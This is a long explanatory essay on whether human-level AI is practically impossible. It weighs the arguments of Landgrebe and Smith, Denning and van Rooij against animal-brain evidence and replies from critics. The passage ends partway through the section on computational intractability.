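# Is human-level artificial intelligence practically impossible? The sceptical arguments and the evidence from animal brains

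## What is claimed to be impossible, and what an animal brain could refute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, the intellectual tasks that humans can. Several large companies are trying to build one, but some philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists argue that nobody ever will, partly because they think the human brain has features that no machine can have. A common reply is that crows, octopuses and elephants solve hard problems with brains that differ greatly from the human brain, so the human design is not the only one that works, and a computer might be another.

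Whether the reply succeeds depends on what exactly the sceptics call impossible, and on what they think intelligence requires.

### Definitions of AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and can replace human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg independently coined the phrase in 2001, and Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin used it as the title of a book.

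Several other definitions have appeared since. OpenAI's charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, gives both this definition and one common in expert surveys, a machine that matches or beats the ordinary worker in most occupations. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) instead compare the machine with a well-educated adult, and specify that they mean human-level AI, not economically valuable AI.

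The choice of standard can settle the answer. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the company's new model GPT-6 Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He stressed how fast the model works through spreadsheets, forms and web pages. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales replied in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he would be amazed if it matched all human cognitive abilities. They were applying different standards, so both could be right.

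*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the definitions by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. These can be all tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks in either group.

The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu's argument against AGI depends on the difference between being able to do a task and being able to learn it. His essay *agi is impossible* (The Hinternet, 2025) defines AGI as a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. His test case was Karakalpak, a Turkic language with about 870,000 speakers, mostly in Uzbekistan, which ChatGPT then handled badly. He expected that gap to close by 2027. But a single village has its own way of speaking, and a single household has its private words, such as those of twins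 who call cows "bows" to get a reaction from their mother. There is always some narrower human practice that the machine has not mastered, so on this definition AGI can never arrive.

After readers objected, he conceded in The Hinternet that defenders of AGI mean a system that could in principle *learn* any such task. It would not need to know Karakalpak already, but it would have to work out the sounds and grammar on first meeting the language and learn to converse in it, as a human linguist might. He still complains that people who talk this way think mainly of office work when they say "task". The concession matters because no human meets the original standard either. Nobody speaks the dialect of every village, so a proof that machines cannot do so would not be evidence that they must fall short of people.

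The learning version also needs limits. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans are general learners at all. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, who plays badly by the standard of ordinary chess programs. They report a reply from Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of any of these, and in practice handle a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

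In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) states the complaint as a theorem. Majumdar argues that nobody can call an agent *A* general without naming a family of tasks *T*, a probability distribution *μ* for how often each task comes up, a measure of performance *Π*, and a budget *B* of computing, memory and data, written together as AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*). To prove that *μ* matters, Majumdar considers an agent that does well on one task and badly on another, with the pass mark set between the two scores. The agent passes if only the first task ever comes up and fails if only the second does.

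A further result concerns modest changes in the mix of tasks. Suppose the standard tolerates failure on a share *δ* of tasks, and there is at least one task at which the agent fails. Now present that task with probability *η*, and otherwise draw tasks as before:

*μ′* = (1 − *η*)*μ* + *η* · (the failed task)

The agent fails with probability at least *η*, so it no longer meets the standard once *η* exceeds *δ*. If the standard allows 5% failures, a shift of 6% is enough. The proof doesn't support Majumdar's description of such shifts as arbitrarily small, because the shift has to exceed the failure rate that the standard allows.

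This applies to humans as well as machines. Every human fails at some tasks, so the same construction would imply that no human has general intelligence. It therefore gives the sceptics no advantage, but the claims "AGI is impossible" and "AGI has arrived" are both incomplete until someone names the tasks.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind come close to meeting that demand. They list ten faculties, eight of them basic (perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, knowledge of one's own thinking, and executive functions such as planning) and two that combine the others (problem solving and social cognition). They would give the same tests to the machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system that scored above the human median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each one. They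 still lack some of the tests they need, and they say the gaps are large for attention, learning and social cognition.

Their framework judges a system by what it accomplishes, not by how it does so. This is the right approach for the argument about animals, because a definition of intelligence that required a human-like brain would exclude crows regardless of what they can do.

### Kinds of impossibility

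The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten ordinary sentences about what cannot or could not be the case, which are true for quite different reasons. Being both a bachelor and married is logically impossible, because the laws of logic, together with the meanings of the words, exclude it. Travelling faster than light involves no contradiction, but it is physically impossible because it conflicts with the laws of nature.

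Something is practically impossible if it is consistent with the laws of logic and physics, but people could not achieve it with any method, data or resources they could obtain. For example, it is practically impossible to forecast whether it will rain in Paris at noon a year from today. The air obeys known physics, but small measurement errors grow so fast that nobody could measure the atmosphere precisely enough.

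Another example in the encyclopedia is that one cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, since nobody has built a plane that fast. This "cannot" is much weaker than the one about rain in Paris, because the trip is impossible only by present methods. A rocket could in principle make it in about half an hour.

Sceptics about AGI do not always make clear which of these they mean. The best-known defenders of "never" are Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They argue that AGI is permanently impossible in practice, though the publisher of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), describes it as "for mathematical reasons impossible", which sounds like a claim of logic, like the impossibility of squaring the circle. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they accept that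 the mind is wholly physical, and they do not say that the workings of a brain would be uncomputable if someone knew them. They argue that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions, and that adequate models "are not and will not become achievable".

It is less clear how permanent this impossibility is meant to be. When the first edition came out, the University at Buffalo's announcement (2022) said that AI would not surpass human intelligence, "not ever". In the same text, Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus. That condition is very demanding, but it leaves open the possibility that the barriers could be overcome. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, holds that the book has shown AGI to be impossible only in practice and only with current mathematics.

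The claim that present methods cannot produce AGI may be true today without ruling out AGI later, because engineers change their methods. To show that AGI can never be built, a sceptic needs a reason that also covers methods nobody has thought of yet.

### Neurons, cortex and common ancestors

The animal evidence comes from anatomy and evolution, and a few terms recur in it.

Neurons are the cells that carry signals in a brain. A neuron receives input from other cells and, if the input is strong enough, sends an electrical pulse along a fibre. The pulse arrives at a synapse, the junction where one neuron passes its signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and neuroscientists think much of learning consists of these changes.

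The neocortex is the outer sheet of the mammalian brain. It has six layers and is a few millimetres thick in humans. Human language, planning and perception depend on it. It belongs to the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which all vertebrates have. In birds, most of the pallium lacks these layers, and many of its neurons sit in clusters. Octopuses are not vertebrates and have no pallium.

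These are differences of architecture, meaning how the parts of a brain or computer system are arranged and connected. The substrate is the material the system is made of, such as living neurons or silicon chips. A crow and a human have different architectures but share a substrate. A program that copied a crow's wiring neuron by neuron would have the crow's architecture on a different substrate. Comparisons between animals therefore involve large differences in architecture but almost none in substrate.

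Birds and bats both fly, but their last common ancestor, the most recent species from which both descend, did not. Flight evolved separately in the two lineages, which biologists call convergent evolution. Intelligence likewise evolved twice if two lineages developed it separately, but only once if both inherited it from an intelligent ancestor. Convergence is seldom complete, though. Bird and bat wings are both modified forelimbs, which the two groups inherited from their common ancestor. Crows and humans also inherited neurons, synapses and a pallium from theirs.

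### What a counterexample refutes

Many arguments from the brain have the following form, where F stands for whatever feature the sceptic has in mind:

1. Whatever is intelligent has F.
2. No machine can have F.
3. Therefore no machine can be intelligent.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Premise 1 covers every intelligent thing, so a single intelligent animal that lacks F makes it false. Suppose F is a six-layered cortex. Crows don't have one, yet they solve problems that require some intelligence, so a six-layered cortex is not necessary for the kind of intelligence crows have.

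The conclusion may still be true for some other reason. Bats fly without feathers, so flight doesn't require them, but this did not show that people could build an aeroplane. People established that through further arguments about lift and engine power, and finally by building one.

A sceptic can also repair premise 1. One way is to restrict it to *human-level* intelligence, and say that this requires a layered cortex. The crow is then no longer a counterexample, because crows do not write proofs or plan harvests, and no other living species could serve as one. Another way is to loosen F, so that intelligence requires a layered cortex or some circuit that does the same job. This may well be true, but the looser F becomes, the harder premise 2 is to defend, because an engineer may be able to make such a circuit.

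The sceptic can instead claim that intelligence requires a feature every animal shares, such as living cells, a metabolism or a body that has to keep itself alive. No animal can refute such a claim, because no animal lacks the feature. Animals can be evidence against the claim that intelligence needs a particular architecture, but not against the claim that it needs a living substrate.

### Four sceptical arguments

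Only some of the arguments against AGI take this form. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people cannot get an adequate model or record of human intelligence to build from. Machine learning relies on new data resembling the training data, and they hold that human behaviour is never stable enough for that. Smith-Ruiu's household words raise a related worry, because people never write most of them down.

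Another argument holds that producing a human-like mind is computationally intractable, even with good data. This means the problem is solvable in principle, but the resources required grow too fast with its size. Anatomy bears on this claim only indirectly, because the claim is about the size of the task and not the layout of the brain.

Evidence from animals can directly test only the argument from special features of the human brain, one feature at a time and within the limits just described.

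Another argument is that current machines still fail at simple tasks. Walsh was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and GPT-6 Astra cannot, and Landgrebe and Smith add that high test scores are often partly due to test questions that had leaked into the training data. This argument goes out of date faster than the other three, because a list of failures from 2025 is poor evidence about a model from late 2026. Even a current list is much stronger evidence that present methods will not produce human-level AI than that no method ever will.

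## The argument that human intelligence cannot be modelled or written down

Landgrebe and Smith base their case against AGI on the limits of what mathematics can describe, not on any particular part of the brain. The computer scientist Peter Denning made a related argument in 2026, that people cannot put most of what they know into words and so cannot pass it on to a machine. If either argument is right, engineers lack something they would need to build AGI and will never get it.

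### The steps of the argument

The 2025 edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* keeps the core argument of the first edition, and Landgrebe and Smith reprint the earlier foreword in it. There Landgrebe and Smith set out the argument roughly as follows:

1. AGI would need a technology at least as intelligent as human beings.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (the brain and nervous system, with the abilities they produce) in software.
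3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

"Complex" is a technical term here. The opposite of a complex system is a "logic system", whose behaviour people can predict from equations and rules. Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, gives the solar system, a phone and a car as examples of logic systems. His examples of complex systems include every organism, every family, the New York Stock Exchange and the climate. He lists the Chernobyl power station as both, because it was predictable while it ran normally and became complex with the power surge of 26 April 1986.

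Jonathan Simon's *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024) summarises the book's seven marks of a complex system. Such a system changes over time and may gain new kinds of parts. How the parts interact depends on what each part is, and several physical forces act on them at once. Energy flows in from outside, so the system does not settle into equilibrium, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. It is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. It is also non-ergodic, a property that the 2026 paper makes central to the argument.

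The model in step 4 has to be "adequate". The book defines a model as adequate if its errors don't stop it from meeting the requirements its builders set, so adequacy depends on the model's purpose. A weather model that is off by a degree may be adequate for choosing a coat but not for predicting whether a road will freeze.

### What ergodicity is

A process is ergodic if its average over time along one history equals its average over all possible histories. For a quantity *X* that changes with time *t*, Landgrebe and Smith write this as

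lim (*T* → ∞) (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*]

The left side is the average of what happens in a single history, followed for a longer and longer time *T*. The right side is the expected value, the average across all histories. An everyday example is an idealised bottle of water at rest. One molecule eventually wanders through the whole bottle, so following it for long enough gives the same average as a snapshot of all the molecules.

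Their example of a process that fails this test is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chance. The average over all players therefore grows by a factor of

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

or 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original stake. That is a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 a round, a loss of about 5%.

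The gap widens as play goes on. If everyone starts with £100, the mean after 100 rounds is over £13,000 (1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the stake). A typical player, with 50 wins and 50 losses, has about 50p (0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 times the stake). A player needs at least 56 wins to come out ahead, which happens to about one in seven, and a few very lucky players hold most of the money. The average over all players is therefore usually a very poor prediction of what will happen to one of them.

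### Does "non-ergodic" mean "impossible to model"?

The gamble suggests that it does not. The gamble is non-ergodic, but one sentence describes it completely, and simple arithmetic gives the probability of every possible result.

The gamble becomes ergodic if, instead of wealth, one measures the logarithm of the factor by which wealth changes in each round. A win counts as ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 and a loss as ln 0.6 ≈ −0.511, so the expected value is about −0.053 a round. One player's average over many rounds converges to the same figure. Whether a process counts as ergodic can therefore depend on the quantity measured, and Landgrebe and Smith include this dependence in their definition.

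They anticipate this difficulty and warn that the simple example "does not generalise to real complex systems". This is fair, since nobody can describe a brain in one sentence. But if the gamble and the brain are both non-ergodic, and only the brain is hard to model, then something other than non-ergodicity must make it hard.

A process can also be ergodic without being predictable. The tosses of a fair coin are ergodic, because the share of heads in one long run approaches one half, but nobody can predict the next toss.

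The argument therefore rests mostly on the other six marks, and it is less clear that any of them rules out a useful model. Simon points out that the equations for several bodies attracting one another by gravity generally have no exact solution, and that such systems can be chaotic. NASA nevertheless landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought samples back, because approximations were good enough. But NASA can't predict the weather a month ahead. Whether an approximation is good enough depends on the system and on what someone wants to know about it.

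Simon also rejects a short proof in the book that no program can adequately model a complex system. The book argues that a running program is a process in a computer, and a computer is a logic system, so the program can only model a logic system. He replies that this confuses what a model is made of with what it models. A weather program runs on a logic system, but it still models the weather. Simon is more impressed by the book's long survey of modelling methods, which finds none good enough for a range of tasks. He accepts step 4 for the sake of argument and attacks other steps.

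### Learning from past data

Modern AI systems learn from examples instead of starting from equations for the brain, so Landgrebe and Smith also need to show that learning from examples cannot produce human-level intelligence.

In supervised learning, a training program adjusts a model *f* until it makes few errors on a set of *n* examples. Each example has an input *xᵢ* and a correct output *yᵢ*, and a function *ℓ* measures how bad each error is. The average error on the examples is

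*R̂*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ *ℓ*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

A model is judged by its expected error on cases it has not seen. Its average error on the training examples is a good guide to this only if the new cases come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the new cases will always come from a different distribution. Good results in training would then not guarantee good performance later, and they conclude that nobody can adequately sample what human intelligence produces.

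The step from "non-ergodic" to "different distribution" is doubtful. Suppose a drawer holds two coins, one that lands heads nine times in ten and another that lands heads once in ten. Someone picks one at random and tosses it forever. Averaged over all possible histories, half the tosses are heads, but in any single history the long-run share is either 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet the chosen coin's probability of heads never changes. An observer who knows what was in the drawer can identify the coin from the majority of the first nine tosses and be right 99.9% of the time.

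The coins also show what is right in the argument. A system that had learned only from the first coin would do badly on the second. Similarly, the data people have collected come from a single stretch of history, and the future may bring situations unlike anything in it. This is a real weakness of machine learning, but it is a matter of degree. More varied data and the ability to notice that circumstances have changed both reduce it.

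A system may succeed even if nothing guarantees that it will. People have no guarantee when they move to another country or start a new job, and they usually manage. Landgrebe and Smith themselves stress that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But then at least one physical system can deal with a non-ergodic world, and they need a further reason why a computer could not.

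Landgrebe and Smith have also argued from the number of possible conversations. After a few exchanges, a conversation could have gone in more ways than there are stars in the galaxy, so no set of training data could cover them all. That is true, but children learn to talk after hearing only a tiny fraction of the possible conversations. A learner needs patterns that carry over from one conversation to another, such as those of grammar. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models have captured most of correct syntax, although the models were trained on only a small fraction of the sentences that syntax allows.

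The 2026 paper ends with the question of whether learning systems can acquire models that stay reliable while the distribution keeps shifting. Its answer is a "confident" no. This may turn out to be correct, but it is a forecast about future research, not a mathematical result.

### Neural networks as universal approximators

Defenders of AGI sometimes appeal to a theorem about neural networks, the web-like programs behind current AI. George Cybenko proved a version of it, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. Take any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded region *K*, and any margin of error *ε*, however small. Then there is a network *g* with a single layer of hidden units such that

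|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| < *ε* for every *x* in *K*

If intelligent behaviour is a function that maps what a person perceives to what they do, then a large enough neural network can approximate that function to any desired accuracy.

Landgrebe and Smith give three reasons why this does not establish that AGI is possible. The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training on limited data will find it. It covers fixed functions on bounded regions, whereas the situations people face are open-ended. And it assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, but they doubt that human behaviour follows one.

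The point about training is correct, and it shows that the theorem alone does not settle the matter. The doubt about a stable function is weaker. A person may answer the same question differently on Monday and on Friday, so no fixed function maps questions to answers. But a fixed function may still map the question and everything relevant that came before it to the probabilities of various answers. The relevant past could be very long, though people remember only part of it.

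Simon thinks the book treats the theorem too much as a limitation, as if it showed that neural networks can only fit curves. He finds it remarkable that one kind of system can approximate so many functions. On either view, the theorem shows that networks are not too simple in form to represent the function, but it doesn't show whether anyone can find the right network.

### Simulating a brain from the laws of physics

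Another argument that AGI is possible comes from physics. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed that a simple idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, can compute any function that a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a much stronger claim, now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Ordinary Turing machines could not do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. A brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle is true, a computer could in theory simulate one.

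Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem, and that modern physics gives it little support. They also argue that it would not help even if it were true, because nobody has or could measure what the simulation requires: the equations for the particular brain, the initial quantum state of its roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and a description of the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information.

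This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to build AGI by copying a brain particle by particle, but few people hope to build it that way. The principle is mainly an answer to those who think that intelligence involves something beyond physics or computation, and Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that it does.

They add that even an exact simulation of one brain "would reproduce one trajectory of a non-ergodic system" and could not forecast an open environment. That standard is too high, since a human brain doesn't contain a complete forecast of its environment either. If a simulated brain received new sights and sounds and responded to them as the original would have, it would be as intelligent as the original.

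### Does the model have to be perfect?

Rapaport says that Landgrebe and Smith mix together two claims in their book. The first is that nobody now knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, and the second is that no such method can exist. He says they need the second claim but give evidence only for the first.

Landgrebe and Smith say that they mean "impossible" mainly in the mathematical sense, and give the halting problem as an example. The problem is to find one procedure that can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing proved that no such procedure exists by showing that assuming one leads to a contradiction. Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith's book contains no proof of this kind about complex systems. They rely partly on the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say concluded that the necessary advance would never come.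 Rapaport answers that prehistoric hunter-gatherers could not have imagined the calculus, but their descendants invented it.

Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI with a perpetual motion machine. Physicists reject perpetual motion because the laws of thermodynamics exclude every possible design, including those nobody has thought of, but no known law excludes every possible model of intelligent behaviour.

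The pair have replied that the limits do come from thermodynamics, and from the nature of mathematics as humans practise it. They say that mathematics describes regularities and that complex systems are irregular. This seems incomplete, because a brain could succeed only by luck if the world had no regularities for it to use, and a machine might be able to use whatever regularities a brain does.

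Rapaport also objects that an imperfect model might be enough. According to the book, self-driving cars must be as reliable as a mathematical proof. He replies that human drivers aren't that reliable, and that the sensible test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. Human intelligence also varies widely, and a machine would only have to fall somewhere within that range.

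Landgrebe and Smith have answered that their argument does not depend on perfection, because nobody can model intelligence at any level of exactness. Their definition of an adequate model partly supports them, since it allows for errors that do not matter. But Rapaport quotes a passage from their book which says that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI meant to replace people in complex tasks. And if adequacy depends on the model's purpose, they have to show that the errors in a model of the brain will always be too large for human-level performance, which is much harder than showing that there will always be errors.

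Turbulence, the irregular swirling of fluids, is one of their main examples of something mathematics cannot predict in detail. Rapaport asks what it has to do with thinking. They have replied that blood flows turbulently through the vessels that supply the neurons, and that electric currents in the brain show similar patterns. Even if this is so, a thinking machine might not need to reproduce those details. Engineers build aircraft without being able to calculate every eddy in the turbulent air around them.

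Step 2, the claim that emulating the human system is the only way to AGI, may be the weakest in the argument. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a person, which means going through the same internal steps, from simulating one, which means getting the same results by any method. AGI needs only the results. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and no ladder is long enough.

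Landgrebe and Smith themselves describe a machine that reached superhuman results without emulating anyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, used strategies that were not in the examples supplied by its engineers, who had no model of a Go player's brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that Go is a closed world with fixed rules, and that the method works only for a narrow set of problems. That reply was reasonable for AlphaGo, but it turns step 2 into a claim about how far such methods will extend, which the mathematics of complex systems does not settle.

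### Coping with the world and copying a brain

Simon finds two arguments in the book, which he calls the Coping Argument and the Emulation Argument. Both are meant to show that the brain is not a computer, by which he means that no computation the brain carries out explains human-level intelligence.

The Coping Argument starts from the claim that some complex systems are impossible to model adequately. People cope with such systems every day. If their brains were computers, they could cope only by modelling those systems adequately, which is impossible. So their brains are not computers.

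Simon replies that "cope" has two meanings here. It could mean doing as well as someone with adequate models of the weather, the stock market and other people. Humans don't cope in that sense. They cannot forecast next month's rain, so they pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion, and most investors fail to beat the market. It could also mean muddling through with rules of thumb, as people do. That does not require an adequate model of anything, and computers can follow rules of thumb.

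Landgrebe and Smith agree that the argument is flawed as Simon states it, but say it isn't theirs. One reason they give is that it refers to an environmental niche, which they say humans don't have because they can turn their intelligence to any subject. However, their 2026 paper comes close to making the same argument. In it they claim that mathematical models cannot capture non-ergodic processes, whereas the human brain responds to them adequately. Simon's question about what counts as an adequate response applies here too.

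According to the Emulation Argument, brains are complex systems, so nobody can model them adequately. This means nobody can emulate them on a computer, and therefore, on this argument, brains are not computers.

Simon answers with a comparison to hurricanes. Nobody can predict exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but meteorologists can model a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, it may be impossible to build a copy of one person that would make all the same choices, but building something with human-level intelligence doesn't require such a copy. Being hard to copy is also not unique to brains. He adds that artificial neural networks are impossible to copy exactly unless one knows all their internal settings, because a slight difference in one connection can change everything that follows.

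He also compares artificial intelligence to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine and sampler. It could not reproduce the small variations in a human drummer's timing, but musicians made music with it anyway. Someone who denied that this was music would have to explain why those variations were essential to music. Similarly, someone who points to a difference between human and artificial intelligence has to show that the difference makes the artificial kind unintelligent.

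Landgrebe and Smith have objected that a computer does not become a complex system just because its output resembles that of one. Their examples of what no machine will do include looking after young children in a playground and answering a heckler wittily. The objection has force against the claim that a computer *is* a brain, but little against AGI, which depends on what a system can do. A machine that could do both tasks would meet that part of the standard, whether or not it was a complex system in their sense.

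Simon says it is still an open question whether brains are computers and whether AGI is possible, which is all he needs to show to answer an argument that AGI is impossible.

Ragnar Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, accepts the argument that AGI is impossible, though he thinks machines may still do great harm through how their use affects people. He repeats the book's example of pauses in conversation, whose proper length depends on whether the occasion is a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, the other person's social standing, and even whether that person is looking at a phone. He also mentions that nobody can model even an archaeum, a very primitive single-celled organism, because more than 100,000 biomolecules interact inside it.

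The example of the archaeum supports the claim that nobody can build a brain molecule by molecule, but not the claim that intelligence requires doing so. The example of pauses is more relevant, because it concerns something people do without being able to say how.

### Knowledge that nobody can put into words

Fjelland places the book in a tradition that includes the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that computers could not acquire human-like intelligence because they have no body, no childhood and no cultural practice. Most AI researchers were then trying to write down facts and rules for a computer to use. Dreyfus thought this would fail because explicit rules play only a small part in what people know how to do. Landgrebe and Smith think he was right, but they base their case on mathematics, while Dreyfus drew on Martin Heidegger's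 philosophy.

Peter Denning makes a similar case in his book *Turing's Mistake*. According to the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach* (Taylor & Francis, 2026), his main concern is tacit knowledge, which people understand but cannot express in words or symbols. He lists five kinds: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture.

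He argues that a computer can work only on data and instructions that someone has encoded in a physical form. People cannot encode tacit knowledge, because they cannot explain it and do not know what they would have to measure in the body to reveal it. He concludes that machines cannot have such knowledge, and he calls this the representation problem.

One of Denning's examples is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a list of facts. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, and Denning says this was still not enough to make computer systems into experts. Another example is a virtuoso violinist, who can play beautifully but cannot tell a pupil how to do it.

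Cyc is good evidence that writing facts down one by one does not work well, but it is not evidence about systems that learn from examples. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, made this point against Dreyfus. According to Fjelland, they suggested that the title of Dreyfus's book should have referred only to rule-based systems "Without Learning".

A learning system can acquire knowledge without anyone stating it. In Smith's own example, English speakers effortlessly pronounce the "th" in "this" with the voice and the "th" in "thing" without it, although few of them know that there are two sounds, let alone what rule they follow. The difference is present in every recording of English speech, so a program that learns to speak from recordings can pick it up without being told. Smith describes speaking a language as a case of knowing how, and in the same paper he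 counts producing and interpreting language among the tasks that AI has already mastered. Machines have therefore already acquired at least some of the knowledge that people cannot state.

The same applies to the violinist. She cannot explain what she does, but cameras and microphones can record her movements and the sound they produce. Denning says that a robot that imitated her would still not grasp how it feels to play or listen, because it has no biological body. That may be true, but it is a claim about feeling, and someone could accept it and still expect the robot to play well.

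Denning also expects neural networks to develop tacit knowledge of their own, which humans will be unable to understand. This weakens his main argument, because it means a machine can have knowledge that nobody has put into words for it. He can still claim that a machine's tacit knowledge will be unlike ours. He thinks it will also fall short of ours, but the difference alone does not show that it will.

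Smith has an argument that avoids this problem. He draws on the philosopher and scientist Michael Polanyi, who held that even science depends on skills that scientists cannot turn into rules, such as a sense of whose results to trust or when a pattern looks wrong. Smith also argues that complex systems have no regular distribution, so nobody can collect representative examples of how to deal with them. In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith say that for practical intelligence, which works unconsciously, "no pertinent training data could ever be made available".

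Data are indeed scarce for some skills. Smith cites tasks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed in 2024 for a proposed bet with Elon Musk, including riding a mountain bike along forest trails, looking after children in an unfamiliar house and caring for a frail elderly person. People rarely record what they see, feel and do in such situations, and the internet contains much more text about babysitting than records of what a good babysitter notices.

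Scarce data can still be obtained, and Polanyi's account of how people acquire such skills suggests one way to do it. His trainee radiologists learn to read X-ray images by looking at many of them while an expert comments, until they begin to see what the expert sees. The expert never has to state a complete set of rules. A machine with cameras and other sensors could also practise and receive correction. Rapaport recalls Turing's 1950 suggestion that people might bring up a machine from a kind of childhood, and asks why there could not be a computable theory of how humans and animals learn. Such training might be slow and expensive, and could fail for reasons nobody has yet discovered, but neither Denning nor Smith has shown that it must fail.

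## The argument that human-level AI needs too much computation

Denning and Smith doubt that people can supply a machine with the right data. Another argument is that, even with the right data, finding a human-like program would take more computation than anyone could ever carry out. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved this mathematically. Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, reaches a similar conclusion from the limits of computer chips and the growing resources needed for further progress.

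### Tractable and intractable problems

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, *n*. They call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning at most about *n*ᶜ steps for some fixed number *c*. If every method needs something like 2ⁿ steps, the problem is intractable.

With *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that takes a billion steps a second would finish *n*² steps in ten microseconds and 2ⁿ steps in 40 trillion years. For a task that needs 2ⁿ steps, a computer a thousand times faster could handle an input only about ten units larger in the same time.

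Van Rooij and colleagues work with NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in NP. NP contains the problems, such as a giant sudoku, whose solutions are easy to check even if they are hard to find. Almost all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems are intractable, but nobody has proved it. A proof would settle the question of whether P equals NP. The result about AGI depends on this belief, but few critics would object to it for that reason.

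### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by learning from examples of human behaviour. They call this task AI-by-Learning.

A situation *s* is a string of *n* bits, each of which records a yes-or-no fact, and a behaviour *b* is another string of bits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation *s*. The engineer can keep drawing examples (*s*, *b*) from a distribution *D* of human situations and behaviours. The task is to find a program, at most *K* bits long, for an algorithm *A* such that

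Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The left side is the probability that *A* does something a human might do in a situation drawn from *D*. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be something a human might do, and *ε*(*n*) is the margin by which *A* has to beat that probability. The engineer's method only has to find such a program with probability at least *δ*(*n*).

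This requirement is very weak, because *δ* and *ε* need only be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d* once *n* is large. If *d* is 2 and *n* is 100, the method need only work once in 10,000 attempts, and the program it finds need only beat chance by a hundredth of a percentage point.

The engineer also works under better conditions than any real engineer. The data contain no errors or bias, and the engineer may use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. A suitable program definitely exists, and it may run quickly.

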